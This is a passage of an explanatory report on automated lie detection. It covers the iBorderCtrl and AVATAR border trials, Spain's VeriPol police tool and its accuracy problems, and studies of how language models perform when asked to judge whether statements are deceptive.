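Official accounts of the trials conflict. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, describes extensive pilot tests in three countries and says the work "validated the basic concept", but gives no error rates. In its answer to a *Parliamentary question* (2020), the European Commission said that, according to the project, the trials reported in the media had involved only the project's own staff. It added that the project "did not envisage the piloting or deployment of an actually working system". The reporter's test is hard to reconcile with that answer.

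The developers gave their critics little detail. The project's spokesperson declined to answer The Intercept's questions, and the project argued on its website that problems such as discrimination could not occur because the test was voluntary. That may be a defence of the trials, but it would not apply to a compulsory system. O'Shea called the critics "misinformed" and would not discuss iBorderCtrl with MIT Technology Review. The Silent Talker company told the magazine that psychologists' objections were "not relevant". It also said that its experiments had involved hundreds of people in total, although some of the results were commercial and confidential.

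The Commission defended the project by saying that independent experts had reviewed it and confirmed its scientific assumptions, including the "statistical significance" of the lie detector. But a tool can be reliably better than guessing, and so reach statistical significance, while still being far too inaccurate to use on travellers. Outsiders could not check the review because the EU refused to release it.

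### Patrick Breyer's lawsuit

Patrick Breyer, a German digital-rights campaigner and Pirate Party politician, asked for documents about the iBorderCtrl project in November 2018. He requested those on its authorisation and those its partners had submitted during the work, including the ethics report, a legal assessment, the publicity plans and the results. The European Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, released one document in full and another in part, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU*. It withheld the others to protect the partners' commercial interests. Breyer sued in March 2019.

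The EU's General Court gave Breyer a partial victory in December 2021. It annulled the agency's decision on two points, because the agency had failed to rule on his request for the authorisation documents and had withheld passages about general questions that did not depend on iBorderCtrl's particular design. But it let the agency keep secret what the partners had written about their own technology, including its legal and ethical implications. The court held that Breyer had not shown an overriding public interest in disclosure, since EU rules already required the partners to publicise their results. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, Breyer had read the blacked-out parts of one document and put the full text online before the ruling, so the judges made him pay the costs he had unreasonably caused.

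He appealed, arguing that the public had a right to examine the reliability of a technology that it had paid for and that could affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023 but found two errors in the General Court's reasoning, as De Bandt's *Breyer Case* explains. The General Court had counted the right of EU institutions and member states to request information about the results as a safeguard for the public's interest, although what they receive stays confidential. It had also relied on the partners' duty to respect fundamental rights, but the Court of Justice pointed out that this duty does not prove the partners complied, and so cannot justify refusing documents that would let people check. Neither error changed the outcome, because the General Court had made both points only for completeness.

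Patrick Breyer received many more documents after the first ruling, but they were heavily redacted. His *iBorderCtrl* lists what remained secret, including how the project dealt with false positives, its assessment of the risk of stigmatising groups, and the technical description of the lie detector. Companies understandably want to hide a design from competitors, but that seems a weaker reason to withhold an assessment of how the design might harm travellers.

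Full disclosure might not have shown how accurate the software was at the border. Breyer says the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted, in reply to his parliamentary questions, that the project had not evaluated the error rate, the share of people labelled as liars, or whether some groups fared worse than others.

### What became of iBorderCtrl

The EU funding ended in August 2019, and the Commission afterwards described iBorderCtrl as research that was never expected to deliver a finished product. But one project document obtained by AlgorithmWatch says the partners had designed each part for quick deployment once the funding ended. The text that Breyer uncovered, from a communications plan, acknowledged that lie detection at borders would need a new legal basis and proposed promoting such legal reforms to members of the European Parliament, the Commission and border authorities.

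*EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) reported that the EU was spending €8 million on a follow-up project, TRESSPASS. One of the project's modules analysed video of interviews for smiles, blinks and hand movements that might indicate insincerity or nervousness. The EU's later AI Act did not ban emotion recognition in migration control. Silent Talker became a business in January 2019. It charged about $10 per minute of video and was in talks with law firms, banks and insurers.

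### AVATAR

AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time) is older than iBorderCtrl and interviews travellers at a kiosk instead of at home. Cameras and other sensors record eye movements, facial expressions, posture and changes in the voice. According to Airport Benchmarking's *AI lie detector developed for airport security*, the system also analyses verbal responses. It then classifies the traveller as green, yellow or red. Green travellers would proceed without further checks, and a human guard would question the rest.

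The US Department of Homeland Security gave the Arizona team $16.5 million over six years for its work on deception, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Deception detection* (2011). The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the EU's border agency, Frontex, also helped fund AVATAR, according to the Policing Project. The Department of Homeland Security allowed a test at the Mexican border in the early 2010s, and the developers later tested the kiosk in airports. Best Practice AI reports that the kiosk, which was meant to shorten queues, was too slow for large numbers of travellers.

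The accuracy claims varied. In 2011 Jay Nunamaker, who led the Arizona team, said that automated methods could reach 80% accuracy, compared with 54% for people. Aaron Elkins, another developer, put it at 60 to 75%, and sometimes 80%, in a news story reposted in HotAir's *The future of border security* (2018). He said this was always better than human accuracy, but the 54% figure does not describe border guards, who can also check documents and databases. If the kiosk were 60% accurate for truthful travellers, it would send four in ten of them for questioning.

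The researchers formed a company, Discern Science, to sell a six-foot version of the kiosk, and by 2020 it had reportedly agreed to a joint venture to market the machine to airports. The company claimed an accuracy of about 85%, but MIT Technology Review found that nobody had independently replicated its results. Asked about the science, Discern's Judee Burgoon said, much as Crockett had, that such systems offer assessments and not binding judgments. They "cannot directly measure deceit", she said, and anyone selling "a straight-out lie detector is a charlatan". On its website, however, Discern told customers that its algorithms were "scientifically proven to detect deception faster and more reliably than any alternative".

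## VeriPol: scoring robbery reports for the Spanish police

iBorderCtrl never went beyond trials, but in October 2018 Spain's National Police introduced a lie detector at stations around the country. VeriPol analysed the text of a robbery report and estimated the probability that the robbery never happened. It is the only text-based lie detector known to have run across a national police force, which used it until 21 October 2024.

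The idea for VeriPol came from Miguel Camacho-Collados, a mathematician who had been a police inspector in Granada. According to Scientific American's *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police*, he was frustrated by how much time his colleagues spent on robberies that turned out to be made up. Some people invent a robbery to claim on their insurance, and others to avoid telling their family that they lost something valuable. Camacho-Collados and three academic researchers built VeriPol to find false reports from their wording alone.

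### The 1,122 reports

In *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2018) report that the training data consisted of 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, of which 534 were true and 588 false. An officer with long interrogation experience spent two years reviewing and labelling reports, and discarded the doubtful ones. According to Scientific American, the reports came from closed cases in which either a court had convicted the thief or the complainant had confessed to inventing the crime.

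These were real statements to the police by people with something to gain or lose, so they are better material than the mock crimes used in most research on lie detection. But closed cases are unusual, since more than 81% of the robbery cases registered in Spain in 2015 remained open. The police are more likely to solve a robbery if the victim saw the robber's face, noted a number plate or found an officer straight away. A classifier trained on closed cases may therefore learn to tell solved robberies from reports that people admitted making up, rather than true reports from false ones. Its true examples would include few honest people who were robbed from behind by a stranger with no witnesses, and liars who fooled the police would be missing from its false examples.

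### From words to a probability

The software first reduced each word to its dictionary form and removed function words such as articles. It also removed the names of provinces and regions, because some police departments were much better than others at finding false reports and the developers did not want place names to count as evidence of lying. It then counted the remaining words, the sentences and the parts of speech, and recorded each count in several ways, such as whether a word appeared at all and its share of the text.

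This produced far more variables than 1,122 reports could support. The developers discarded words that appeared in 1% of the reports or fewer, since a rare word can turn up only in false reports by chance. They also discarded words that appeared in almost every report with little variation. A first regression then set the weights of unhelpful variables to zero, and a second one calculated the final weights for those that remained. VeriPol combined them in the standard formula for logistic regression:

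p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the report is false, each *x* is a variable, each *b* is its weight, and *b₀* is a constant. A positive weight raises *p*. The word "day", for example, has a weight of 0.48, so its presence multiplies the estimated odds of falsehood by about 1.6. "Bus" has a weight of −0.52 and multiplies them by about 0.6. VeriPol labelled a report false if *p* was above 0.5, but officers saw the probability and could apply a stricter threshold.

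Many of the other weights are intuitive. "Insurance", "lawyer", "iPhone", "cash" and "two hundred" counted towards a false report, as did "helmet", "backpack" and "behind", which appear in stories about an attacker the victim could not see. "Neighbour", "doctor", "beard", "to shout" and "to wrestle" counted towards a true one. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that true reports contain more detail and focus on the struggle with the robber, while false ones are shorter and focus on the stolen property.

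Other weights are harder to explain. The paper does not explain why "Chinese" counted towards truth. A word that can mean either dark-haired or dark-skinned did too, so a complainant who blamed a dark-skinned stranger could have gained a little credibility. "Grand", from the name of a Samsung phone, counted towards truth in the list of weights, but the paper's discussion presents it as a sign of insurance fraud. This shows how easy it is to find a plausible explanation for a weight after the fact, even one that gets the weight's direction wrong.

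The weights also put some honest victims at a disadvantage. Someone robbed from behind by a man in a motorcycle helmet can say little about the robber's face. If the robber took an iPhone and the victim needs the report for an insurance claim, a truthful account will contain several of the words associated with lying.

### Whose words were they?

Police officers wrote the reports that VeriPol scored, typing up an account after listening to the complainant. "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says," one officer said in AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*. Officers might also change a complaint recorded online when the complainant came to the station to sign it.

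Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues (2024), in *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain*, regard this as a basic flaw. Their team at the University of Valencia studied VeriPol for a human rights organisation and finished its research in November 2022. In their paper, VeriPol's developers promise to explain "how we lie to the police", but the software analysed how the police write down what they hear. An officer who doubts a story may write it up differently, perhaps without meaning to. VeriPol's score could then reflect the officer's own suspicion while appearing to be independent of it.

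The published weights show how this could happen. Every report contained a standard warning about making a statement in "disregard" of the truth. That word made up a larger share of a short report than of a long one, so its positive weight penalised short reports. A busy or sceptical officer could make a report shorter by asking fewer questions. VeriPol also counted negations, such as "has not suffered injuries" and "did not attend a medical facility", towards falsehood. Those phrases read like answers to an officer's questions, and an unhurt victim would give the same answers.

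People who speak little Spanish could be at particular risk, because their accounts may be brief and pass through an interpreter or the officer's own translation. When the Valencia team asked whether the 1,122 reports represented people of different ages, regions and backgrounds, the police said they must, without explaining why. Martínez Garay and colleagues had no data to check whether VeriPol flagged some groups more often than others, so nobody has tested whether it discriminates.

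### How accurate it was in tests

The developers tested VeriPol by scoring each of the 1,122 reports with a model fitted to the other 1,121. VeriPol classified 91.5% of the reports correctly. It flagged 545 of the 588 false reports (92.7%) and wrongly flagged 52 of the 534 true ones (9.7%). Many of those 52 had scores only slightly above 0.5, so a higher threshold would have prevented a good number of the wrong flags.

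These figures may be too favourable. The paper does not make clear whether the developers chose the variables afresh in each round. The settings it lists for competing methods imply a fixed set of 160 variables, which suggests that the developers chose the set once, using all the reports. If so, each report influenced the choice of variables for the model that later classified it.

The developers also gave 659 of the reports to two experienced officers. One was right 76% of the time and the other 73%, compared with 93% for VeriPol on the same reports. The first officer judged 37% of the true reports to be false and the second 61%, while VeriPol misclassified 11% of them. If officers are this suspicious at work, a tool like VeriPol could protect honest victims from being disbelieved. But the officers saw only anonymised text, whereas in a real investigation they would be able to question people.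 VeriPol also had the advantage of being trained on hundreds of reports labelled in the same way as those in the test.

### What the confessions in Málaga and Murcia prove

In June 2017 the police tried VeriPol for a week at four stations in Murcia and for another week at six in Málaga. Two officers expert in false reports went to each city to install the software, give a short course and supervise the work. VeriPol scored all new robbery reports and every case from 2017 that was still open. Investigators then questioned complainants whose reports scored high, and 83.54% of those questioned confessed to lying.

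Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues treat this percentage as a minimum for the share of VeriPol's flags that were correct, because some liars may have refused to confess. That follows only if investigators questioned everyone VeriPol flagged, or a fair sample of them, and nobody confessed falsely. The paper does not report how many people VeriPol flagged. If investigators began with the stories that also looked suspicious to them, the confession rate partly measures their own judgment.

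The developers also compared the number of false cases closed in the pilot with the average for the whole of June in earlier years, which was about three in Murcia and 12 in Málaga. The text of their paper gives 25 and 39 for the pilot, but its table gives 31 and 49, as do Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados in *Applications of Data Science in Policing*. Neither total gives exactly 83.54% when divided by a whole number of people questioned. Either pair is a large increase, but the pilot drew on more than five months of open cases and brought in specialists to supervise the work. It had no similar stations where the specialists went through open cases without VeriPol, so it can't show how much of the increase was due to the software.

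A confession to inventing a crime is evidence that the report was false, since the person gives up an insurance claim and risks a fine. Most of those who confessed in the pilot may well have filed false reports. But an officer who has just seen a report scored as probably false may press harder and be slower to accept an innocent explanation. Some honest people will then say whatever ends the interview, particularly if they have little hope of getting their phone back anyway. The developers' paper cites research on false confessions. A confession would prove more if it led to something the police could check, such as the supposedly stolen phone, but the published results don't mention any such evidence. It would also have helped to have officers who did not know the scores question some complainants with low scores, and to compare the confession rates.

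Liberatore and colleagues report that all 21 officers who answered a questionnaire after the pilot thought VeriPol could be useful for investigating robberies. The head of the National Police decided to build it into the force's reporting system.

### Six years in police stations

VeriPol eventually became available at about 240 stations. An investigator pressed a button and immediately saw a percentage. Investigators who thought a report was probably false, because of the score or for other reasons, usually called the complainant back for more questions. The police gave no instructions on when to use VeriPol or what to do about a high score. They told the Valencia team that they did not want to provoke resistance from officers and knew the tool still needed an evaluation. Leaving these decisions to officers limited the software's influence on the outcome, but it also meant that two people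 with similar stories could be treated differently at different stations.

AlgorithmWatch, using Interior Ministry figures, reported that officers had run about 84,000 complaints through VeriPol by October 2020, including 49,702 in 2019, the only full year in the data. According to the same article, officers used VeriPol for pickpocketing and purse snatching as well as robbery. Police counted 29,357 violent robberies in 2019, so many of the 49,702 complaints must have concerned other thefts, unless officers ran some reports more than once. This matters because pickpocketing victims often notice nothing at the time, so they cannot describe a struggle or the thief.

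Use of VeriPol then collapsed, and in 2022 the police ran only 3,762 reports through it up to the autumn, when they gave the Valencia team their figures. They identified 511 false robbery reports in that period but could not tell in how many of those cases anyone had used the tool. Some officers had never received training, and some thought VeriPol inaccurate. The police also had reasons not to promote it. The developers had provided the software free of charge but wanted payment for monitoring and updating it, and the two sides had not yet signed an agreement. Apart from about a thousand reports added in the first year, VeriPol still depended on reports of robberies from 2015. The police recognised that thieves' habits and favourite targets change, and that the original accuracy might no longer hold. A police chief told the press in 2019 that accuracy had risen to 96%, but by late 2022 nobody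 had done a new study of the tool's performance in everyday use.

### How many flags were right?

VeriPol's error rates in the developers' test can be used to estimate how often its flags were correct in practice. The police found, by any method, that 2,338 of the 49,702 complaints from 2019 were false (4.7%). If these were the only false complaints, and VeriPol made mistakes at the same rates as in the test, it would have flagged about 2,167 of them and about 4,612 of the 47,364 true ones. Only 32% of its flags would have been correct, compared with 91% in the developers' mix of reports, where more than half were false.

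The police classed a complaint as false only once the complainant admitted it, so the real share was probably higher than 4.7%. If it was 20%, about 70% of the flags would have been right. But the error rates come from the same 1,122 carefully selected reports that the developers used to build the model, and VeriPol may have done worse on ordinary ones.

A source at the ministry told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20. This does not fit the published error rates. At those rates, VeriPol would flag nearly one complaint in ten even if every complaint were true. The source may have confused flags with proven cases, or officers may have used a stricter threshold than the developers did.

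The percentage shown to officers had a similar problem. VeriPol learned from reports of which 52% were false, and the paper describes no adjustment for settings where false reports are rarer. If 4.7% of complaints are false, a complaint that scores 80% has only about a 15% chance of being false, even if the scores were accurate for the training reports. The score would have to reach about 96% before the complaint was as likely to be false as true. An officer without statistical training would have had no reason to suspect this.

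The developers believed that lies were far more common. Official statistics for 2015 showed that 3.98% of robbery reports were proven false, but the police department that was best at detecting false reports had a rate of 57.68%. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues suggested that the rate might be similar across the country, since most robberies remained unsolved. If 57% of reports were false, about 93% of VeriPol's flags would be correct. But one exceptional department is weak evidence about a whole country, and Martínez Garay and colleagues object that a robbery may go unsolved because the victim did not know the robber and the encounter lasted only seconds.

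Police figures from the years VeriPol was in use did not support the developers' estimate either. If more than half of all robbery reports had been false and VeriPol had caught most of them, the proportion found to be false should have risen sharply after 2018. It was 4.45% in 2018 and 3.96% in 2019, and had fallen to 2.38% by 2022. False reports may never have been very common, or VeriPol may have missed them, or officers may have ignored the tool. The figures for the later years are especially hard to interpret because VeriPol was being used less.

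### Did it deter false reports?

The police preferred another explanation, that fear of VeriPol stopped people from lying. Deterrence had been part of the plan from the start, and the developers argued that publicity alone would prevent some false reports. A senior officer announced that the share of reports found to be false had dropped by 40% in the first two months of 2019.

VeriPol may have deterred some people from filing false reports, but judging by the longer record, it accounts for little of the decline in detected cases. The police detected 1,685 invented violent robberies in 2015 and 1,259 in 2017, before the national launch. The number was 1,212 in 2019 and fell to 640 in 2020, when the pandemic kept people off the streets. The law had also changed. Since 2015 the police have generally kept reports without a known suspect instead of sending them to a judge. In 2018 the Supreme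 Court held that an invented crime that never reaches a judge does not meet the definition of the offence. Martínez Garay and colleagues suggest that officers may therefore have put less effort into identifying false reports, which would lower the count even if people lied as often as before.

The developers also had arguments for VeriPol that did not depend on deterrence. An invented robbery takes up investigators' time and distorts the crime figures that the police use to plan their work. Before VeriPol, the share of reports that the police identified as false ranged from 0 to 20% across urban areas, which experts attributed to differences in officers' skill and priorities. A common tool could have reduced that variation. The developers also suggested using the scores to decide which cases to look at first, without labelling anyone a liar, and left every decision to the officer. The police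 said they would rather accept some false reports than abandon a real victim. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if officers know how often a high score is wrong, and nobody was collecting the data needed to find out.

### Why the police dropped it

The public learned of VeriPol's end through a request for information. In February 2023 the Spanish investigative newsroom Civio asked the Interior Ministry for technical details, and the ministry refused. The national transparency council ruled in Civio's favour that October, but the ministry sent only links to press releases. When Civio asked in December 2024 which stations used VeriPol and how often it classified complaints as false, the ministry replied that the police had stopped using it on 21 October. It again refused to release the usage data, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol*.

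The ministry's stated reason was that VeriPol lacked validity in judicial proceedings. This is odd, because the police had always described the tool as an aid to investigators, who can follow up a lead that no court would accept as evidence. The explanation also leaves open whether the ministry thought VeriPol was inaccurate. Civio points out that the decision came about three months after Spain's official gazette published the EU's AI Act, which places stricter requirements on lie detectors, and within weeks of the Valencia report. The ministry mentioned neither the Act nor the report, and it has not published figures on how many of the people VeriPol flagged had told the truth.

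## How well language models tell lies from truth

VeriPol did much better in its developers' test than software usually does when judging truthfulness from words alone. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 3,653 models from 289 reports covering 25 years of research. The estimated average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for a test with equal numbers of truths and lies, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the models were trained classifiers, and only 511 were large language models.

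Methods that involve no machine learning do about as well. People who score transcripts by hand for signs such as sensory detail average about 70% accuracy, and interviewers who ask questions designed to make lying mentally harder reach 71%. Loconte and colleagues infer from these similar results that the limit for detecting lies from words is 70 to 75%, and that current research methods are unlikely to raise it. Individual classifiers can still score higher on a particular dataset, as VeriPol did.

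The classifiers also made poor use of the fact that one answer is often much more common than the other. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a program would score by always giving the more common answer.

### What moves the average

Accuracy depended more on how researchers obtained true and false statements than on which software they used. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used statements that researchers could verify individually, for example because participants described a video that the researchers had also seen. In 110 reports, researchers typically told some people to lie and others to be honest, and had little control over what the liars made up. In another 75, researchers inferred whether statements were true from sources such as a court's decision or readers' impressions.

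Compared with verifiable material, predicted accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher when researchers relied on instructions to lie. It was 5.2 points lower when they inferred the labels from a plausible substitute such as a judge's decision. A tool built on past asylum decisions would have labels of that kind at best. (For labels based on weaker evidence, such as impressions, the analysis predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, far worse than guessing. Loconte and colleagues advise caution about this number, because almost all of those labels came from one kind of online source.)

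The source of the statements made a bigger difference. Predicted accuracy was 18.5 points higher for online experiments than for offline ones, such as laboratory studies. This may be because researchers can collect more statements online, which gives a classifier more training data.

Models were 4.7 points less accurate on average when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, and researchers ran this test on only 24% of models. Some results were much worse than this average. In earlier studies that Loconte and colleagues cite, classifiers that could detect false opinions did no better than guessing on false statements about intentions. An asylum office or insurer that bought a ready-made classifier would also be applying it to statements unlike those in its training data.

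Newer software helped little. Large language models, which researchers mostly used through prompts, scored 1.2 points below simple statistical methods such as the logistic regression in VeriPol. Smaller language models such as BERT scored 3.5 points above the simple methods, probably because researchers had fine-tuned them (trained them further on labelled statements). The review includes only 12 reports on large language models and covers literature up to 2025.

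### Does the software beat people?

Loconte and colleagues argue that computational methods are the best available way to detect lies from words. Unaided people, including professionals, are right only slightly more often than chance. Software can combine many weak cues, learn from new data and process large numbers of statements without coding by hand. They suggest that software may be more immediately useful for finding and counting the verbal cues that people now score by hand, and they don't conclude that it should give the verdict. Where the stakes are high, they prefer simple models that people can understand, unless a more complex one is clearly more accurate.

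The accuracy figures of 54% for people and 74.4% for software are not directly comparable. The people in Bond and DePaulo's studies judged strangers and usually had no labelled examples to learn from, whereas a trained classifier may have seen thousands of statements of the same type as those in the test. For offline experiments, which are probably the closest match to those human studies, Loconte and colleagues' analysis predicts 62% accuracy, with a confidence interval of 45% to 76%, so the software might have been no better than guessing. It is fairer to compare people and software on the same statements. VeriPol outperformed two police officers in such a test, though only the software had learned from labelled reports.

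The pooled figure also comes from a skewed selection of lies. Of the reports, 42% were about fake reviews and 82% used English. Seventy-four used the same collection of hotel reviews, whose compilers took the genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to write the fake ones. A classifier could therefore do well on this collection by learning differences between travellers' and paid workers' writing that have nothing to do with lying.

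About 64% of the reports studied fabricated stories, but in everyday life people more often put a false detail into an otherwise true one. An asylum applicant might describe real persecution but give a false date or conceal part of their route. Training a classifier on invented accounts of hotel stays does little to prepare it for such a case.

Loconte and colleagues had no suitable way to test for publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish their better results, so the true average accuracy may be lower than 74.4%. But even 74.4% would be too low to base a verdict on, because if few claimants lied, most of the people flagged as liars would be honest.

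### Asking a language model for a verdict

In 12 experiments published in 2025, Markowitz and Levine prompted the model gemini-1.5-flash to judge whether people in recordings were lying or telling the truth. Michigan State University (2025), where Markowitz works, reports that the experiments involved more than 19,000 AI participants. These were runs of a single model under different personas, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, so their judgments were not independent. The personas made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias.

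The model's judgments depended heavily on the topic. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, on statements about feelings towards friends, and it judged 71.7% of those statements true. When speakers denied under interrogation that they had cheated, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying.

TUN's *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI in Detecting Human Deception* gives the model's accuracy as 85.8% on lies and 19.5% on truths, which fits the interrogations much better than the statements about friends. If half the speakers lied, overall accuracy would be about 53%, close to the human average. If only one in ten lied, it would drop to about 26%, because the model would classify most honest speakers as liars.

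Markowitz and Levine found such a drop in interviews where human judges are right more than 70% of the time. The model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic. A judge who believed everyone would have done far better. The result also shows why a test with equal numbers of truths and lies can hide a strong bias towards either answer, since the bias lowers accuracy only slightly in such a test.

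### One set of statements, seven theories

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (August 2026), Markowitz and Levine show how easily a bias can change. They gave 700 statements from earlier research to the language models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game.

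Each model judged every statement under seven theories of deception. The instructions summarised the theory's main principles and required the model to answer either "truthful" or "deceptive". In half of the runs, software also searched a library of the theory's most important publications and added the six most relevant passages to the instructions, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The experiment produced 39,200 verdicts.

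The passages did not improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without them. Markowitz and Levine call the runs without passages a baseline, but those runs also included the summary of the theory, so the comparison does not measure how the models would have done without the theory.

The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy but a huge effect on how often the models believed people:

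| Theory in the instructions | Statements judged true | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | 32.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% | 55.2% |
| Details and complications | 46.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 58.8% |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 55.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 53.2% |
| Four-factor theory | 58.3% | 59.7% | 43.8% | 53.2% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 58.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% | 50.9% |
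| Information manipulation theory | 68.2% | 67.6% | 31.0% | 52.7% |
| Truth-default theory | 88.1% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 57.9% |

The extremes follow from the content of the theories. According to the verifiability approach, honest people offer details that somebody could check and liars avoid them. Many honest statements contain few such details, so models that looked for them judged most statements to be lies. Levine's truth-default theory holds that most communication is honest and that people normally believe one another. Models given this theory judged nearly all statements true. The summary alone was enough to produce the effect. Without any retrieved passages, the models still judged 35.2% of statements true under the verifiability approach and 88.2% under truth-default theory.

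The overall accuracy figures overstate the models' ability to tell lies from truth, because 416 of the 700 statements were true. A program that called every statement true would have scored 59.4%, slightly more than the models scored with the best of the seven theories. If half the statements had been lies, the models' accuracy under truth-default theory would have been about 51%.

### Why the swing matters more than the average

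Suppose an office uses such a model to screen 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom are lying, and the error rates in the table apply. If the instructions include truth-default theory, the model will flag 13 of the liars and about 102 honest people. If they include the verifiability approach instead, it will flag 78 of the liars and about 545 honest people. That change in the instructions puts about 443 more honest people under suspicion, even though the claimants' statements are the same.

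In either case, a flag is only weak evidence that a claimant is lying. Of all the claimants, 10% are lying, compared with about 11% of those flagged under truth-default theory and about 13% of those flagged under the verifiability approach. An average accuracy of 55% or 58% does not show this. Knowing that the software is about as accurate as a person would also not help an honest claimant if the instructions largely determine whether it flags one in nine honest people or three in five.

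How trusting or suspicious instructions should make a model depends on the material, so instructions that work well on one kind may fail badly on another. Under Ekman's leakage approach, without retrieved passages, the models judged 83% of the hotel reviews true but only 25% of the students' statements in one set of cheating interviews. Since 84% of those statements were true, the models judged most of the true ones false. To find the right balance for asylum interviews, an office would need a collection of interviews in which it already knew who had lied.

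Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most likely to judge statements true. This bias raises accuracy in a collection where most statements are true, so the overall score doesn't show how much of the model's lead came from telling truths and lies apart. An office that switched models might flag many more or many fewer people, even if it kept the same instructions.

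### Arguments about camels

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) defines deception by what the writer believes, because people can honestly say false things and can argue for true things they don't believe. The researchers showed people in Germany and the United Kingdom pairs of conflicting claims, such as that camels store fat in their humps and that they store water there. Each person chose the claim they believed most strongly, then wrote one argument for it and another for the opposite claim, with a bonus promised for convincing arguments. The researchers counted the argument against the writer's belief as deceptive, even if its facts were correct.

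This produced 968 German and 804 English texts, half of them deceptive. The researchers also used 1,031 German texts from an earlier version, in which people reported their beliefs only after writing. They measured features that other studies had linked to lying, such as pronouns, negative emotion, vocabulary and sentence length. None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections.

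Some correlations in four older English collections were significant, but they were weak and did not carry over from one collection to the next. In two collections of opinions, honest statements scored higher than lies on a standard measure of how "authentic" a text sounds, but they scored lower in a collection about people's plans for the coming week.

The models' accuracy did not carry over either. One fine-tuned language model scored nearly 0.8 on a collection of opinions about topics such as abortion, on a scale where random answers score about 0.5. On the new collections, it and the other classifiers stayed close to 0.5. Prompted models generally did no better. The researchers varied the instructions they gave to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, and the best scores were between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from one set of instructions that reached 0.73 mainly because the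 model called everything deceptive. Larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, were not substantially better.

The instructions again changed the bias. When the researchers simply asked for a verdict, the models tended to call the arguments truthful. The smaller models called many more arguments deceptive when told to reason step by step before answering. The larger models' verdicts changed much less, and they tended to call the arguments truthful whatever the instructions.

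These results are good evidence against the idea that lies have the same verbal signs everywhere, but weaker evidence about how people lie to officials. The writers had little at stake and were arguing about general knowledge, not describing their own lives. They had also been told to argue a side, as debaters are, and might not have thought of it as lying. Velutharambath and colleagues accept that lies with serious consequences could have clearer verbal signs.

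### Testimony from real trials

Models have done better on lies told in court, which have serious consequences. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 121 video clips from real trials. GPT-4o was right about 79.6% of the time when given the transcript and some labelled examples from other clips. Its best accuracy was 74.5% on the hotel reviews and 55.7% on statements about people the speakers liked or disliked.

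Nobody knows for certain who lied in the trial clips. Testimony is labelled deceptive after a guilty verdict and truthful after an acquittal or exoneration. A model that scores 79.6% has therefore matched the case outcome in about four clips out of five, and some of those outcomes may have been wrong. The model may also have picked up differences unrelated to lying. Someone cleared after years in prison, for example, will probably talk about different things from a defendant still on trial.

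The labelled examples seem to have improved accuracy. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-4o was right 71.7% of the time. It reached 79.6% when the researchers chose equal numbers of truths and lies that resembled the transcript it was judging. Markowitz and Levine used the same 121 transcripts without any examples in their 2026 experiment, and average accuracy under most of the theories was between 56% and 64%. An office that doesn't know which of its past claimants lied could not provide labelled examples.

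The general-purpose models also did poorly with video. LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL scored 52% and 51% from the pictures alone. A conventional neural network that the researchers trained on the clips scored 82%, though with the same doubtful labels.

Most of the models in these studies are now old. The most recent are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and no study included the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may be better at noticing contradictions or comparing a story with known facts, so 54.6% is not necessarily the limit of what AI can do. But greater ability would not help when the words contain no sign of the lie. The arguments about camels may be such a case, and only a test on statements with reliable ground truth could show how common such cases are.

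### Whom the models misjudge

Researchers have measured how accuracy differs between languages, but they have done much less to find out which honest people the models accuse. In *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025) tested fairly small models on reviews and personal opinions in five languages from six countries. Models they had fine-tuned on English statements were usually the most accurate, with a large lead in English and Dutch and a smaller one in Spanish, Italian and Romanian. A version of Llama adapted for Romanian was right 50.2% of the time when given no examples.

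These gaps do not show that the models treat speakers of some languages unfairly. The collections also differ in subject and in how researchers gathered them. A model may be less accurate in Romanian because it labels too many lies as true, which would not harm honest Romanian speakers. To test for unfairness, researchers would need to measure the share of honest speakers of each language whom a model labels as liars, using comparable statements.

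Velutharambath and colleagues tested language models on arguments written in German and English. When told to reason step by step, the models often labelled many more honest texts deceptive in German than in English. The researchers consider the differences between the languages fairly minor overall, and suggest that they may arise because the models learned mostly from English. Still, they measured a difference in false accusations, at least for those models and instructions.

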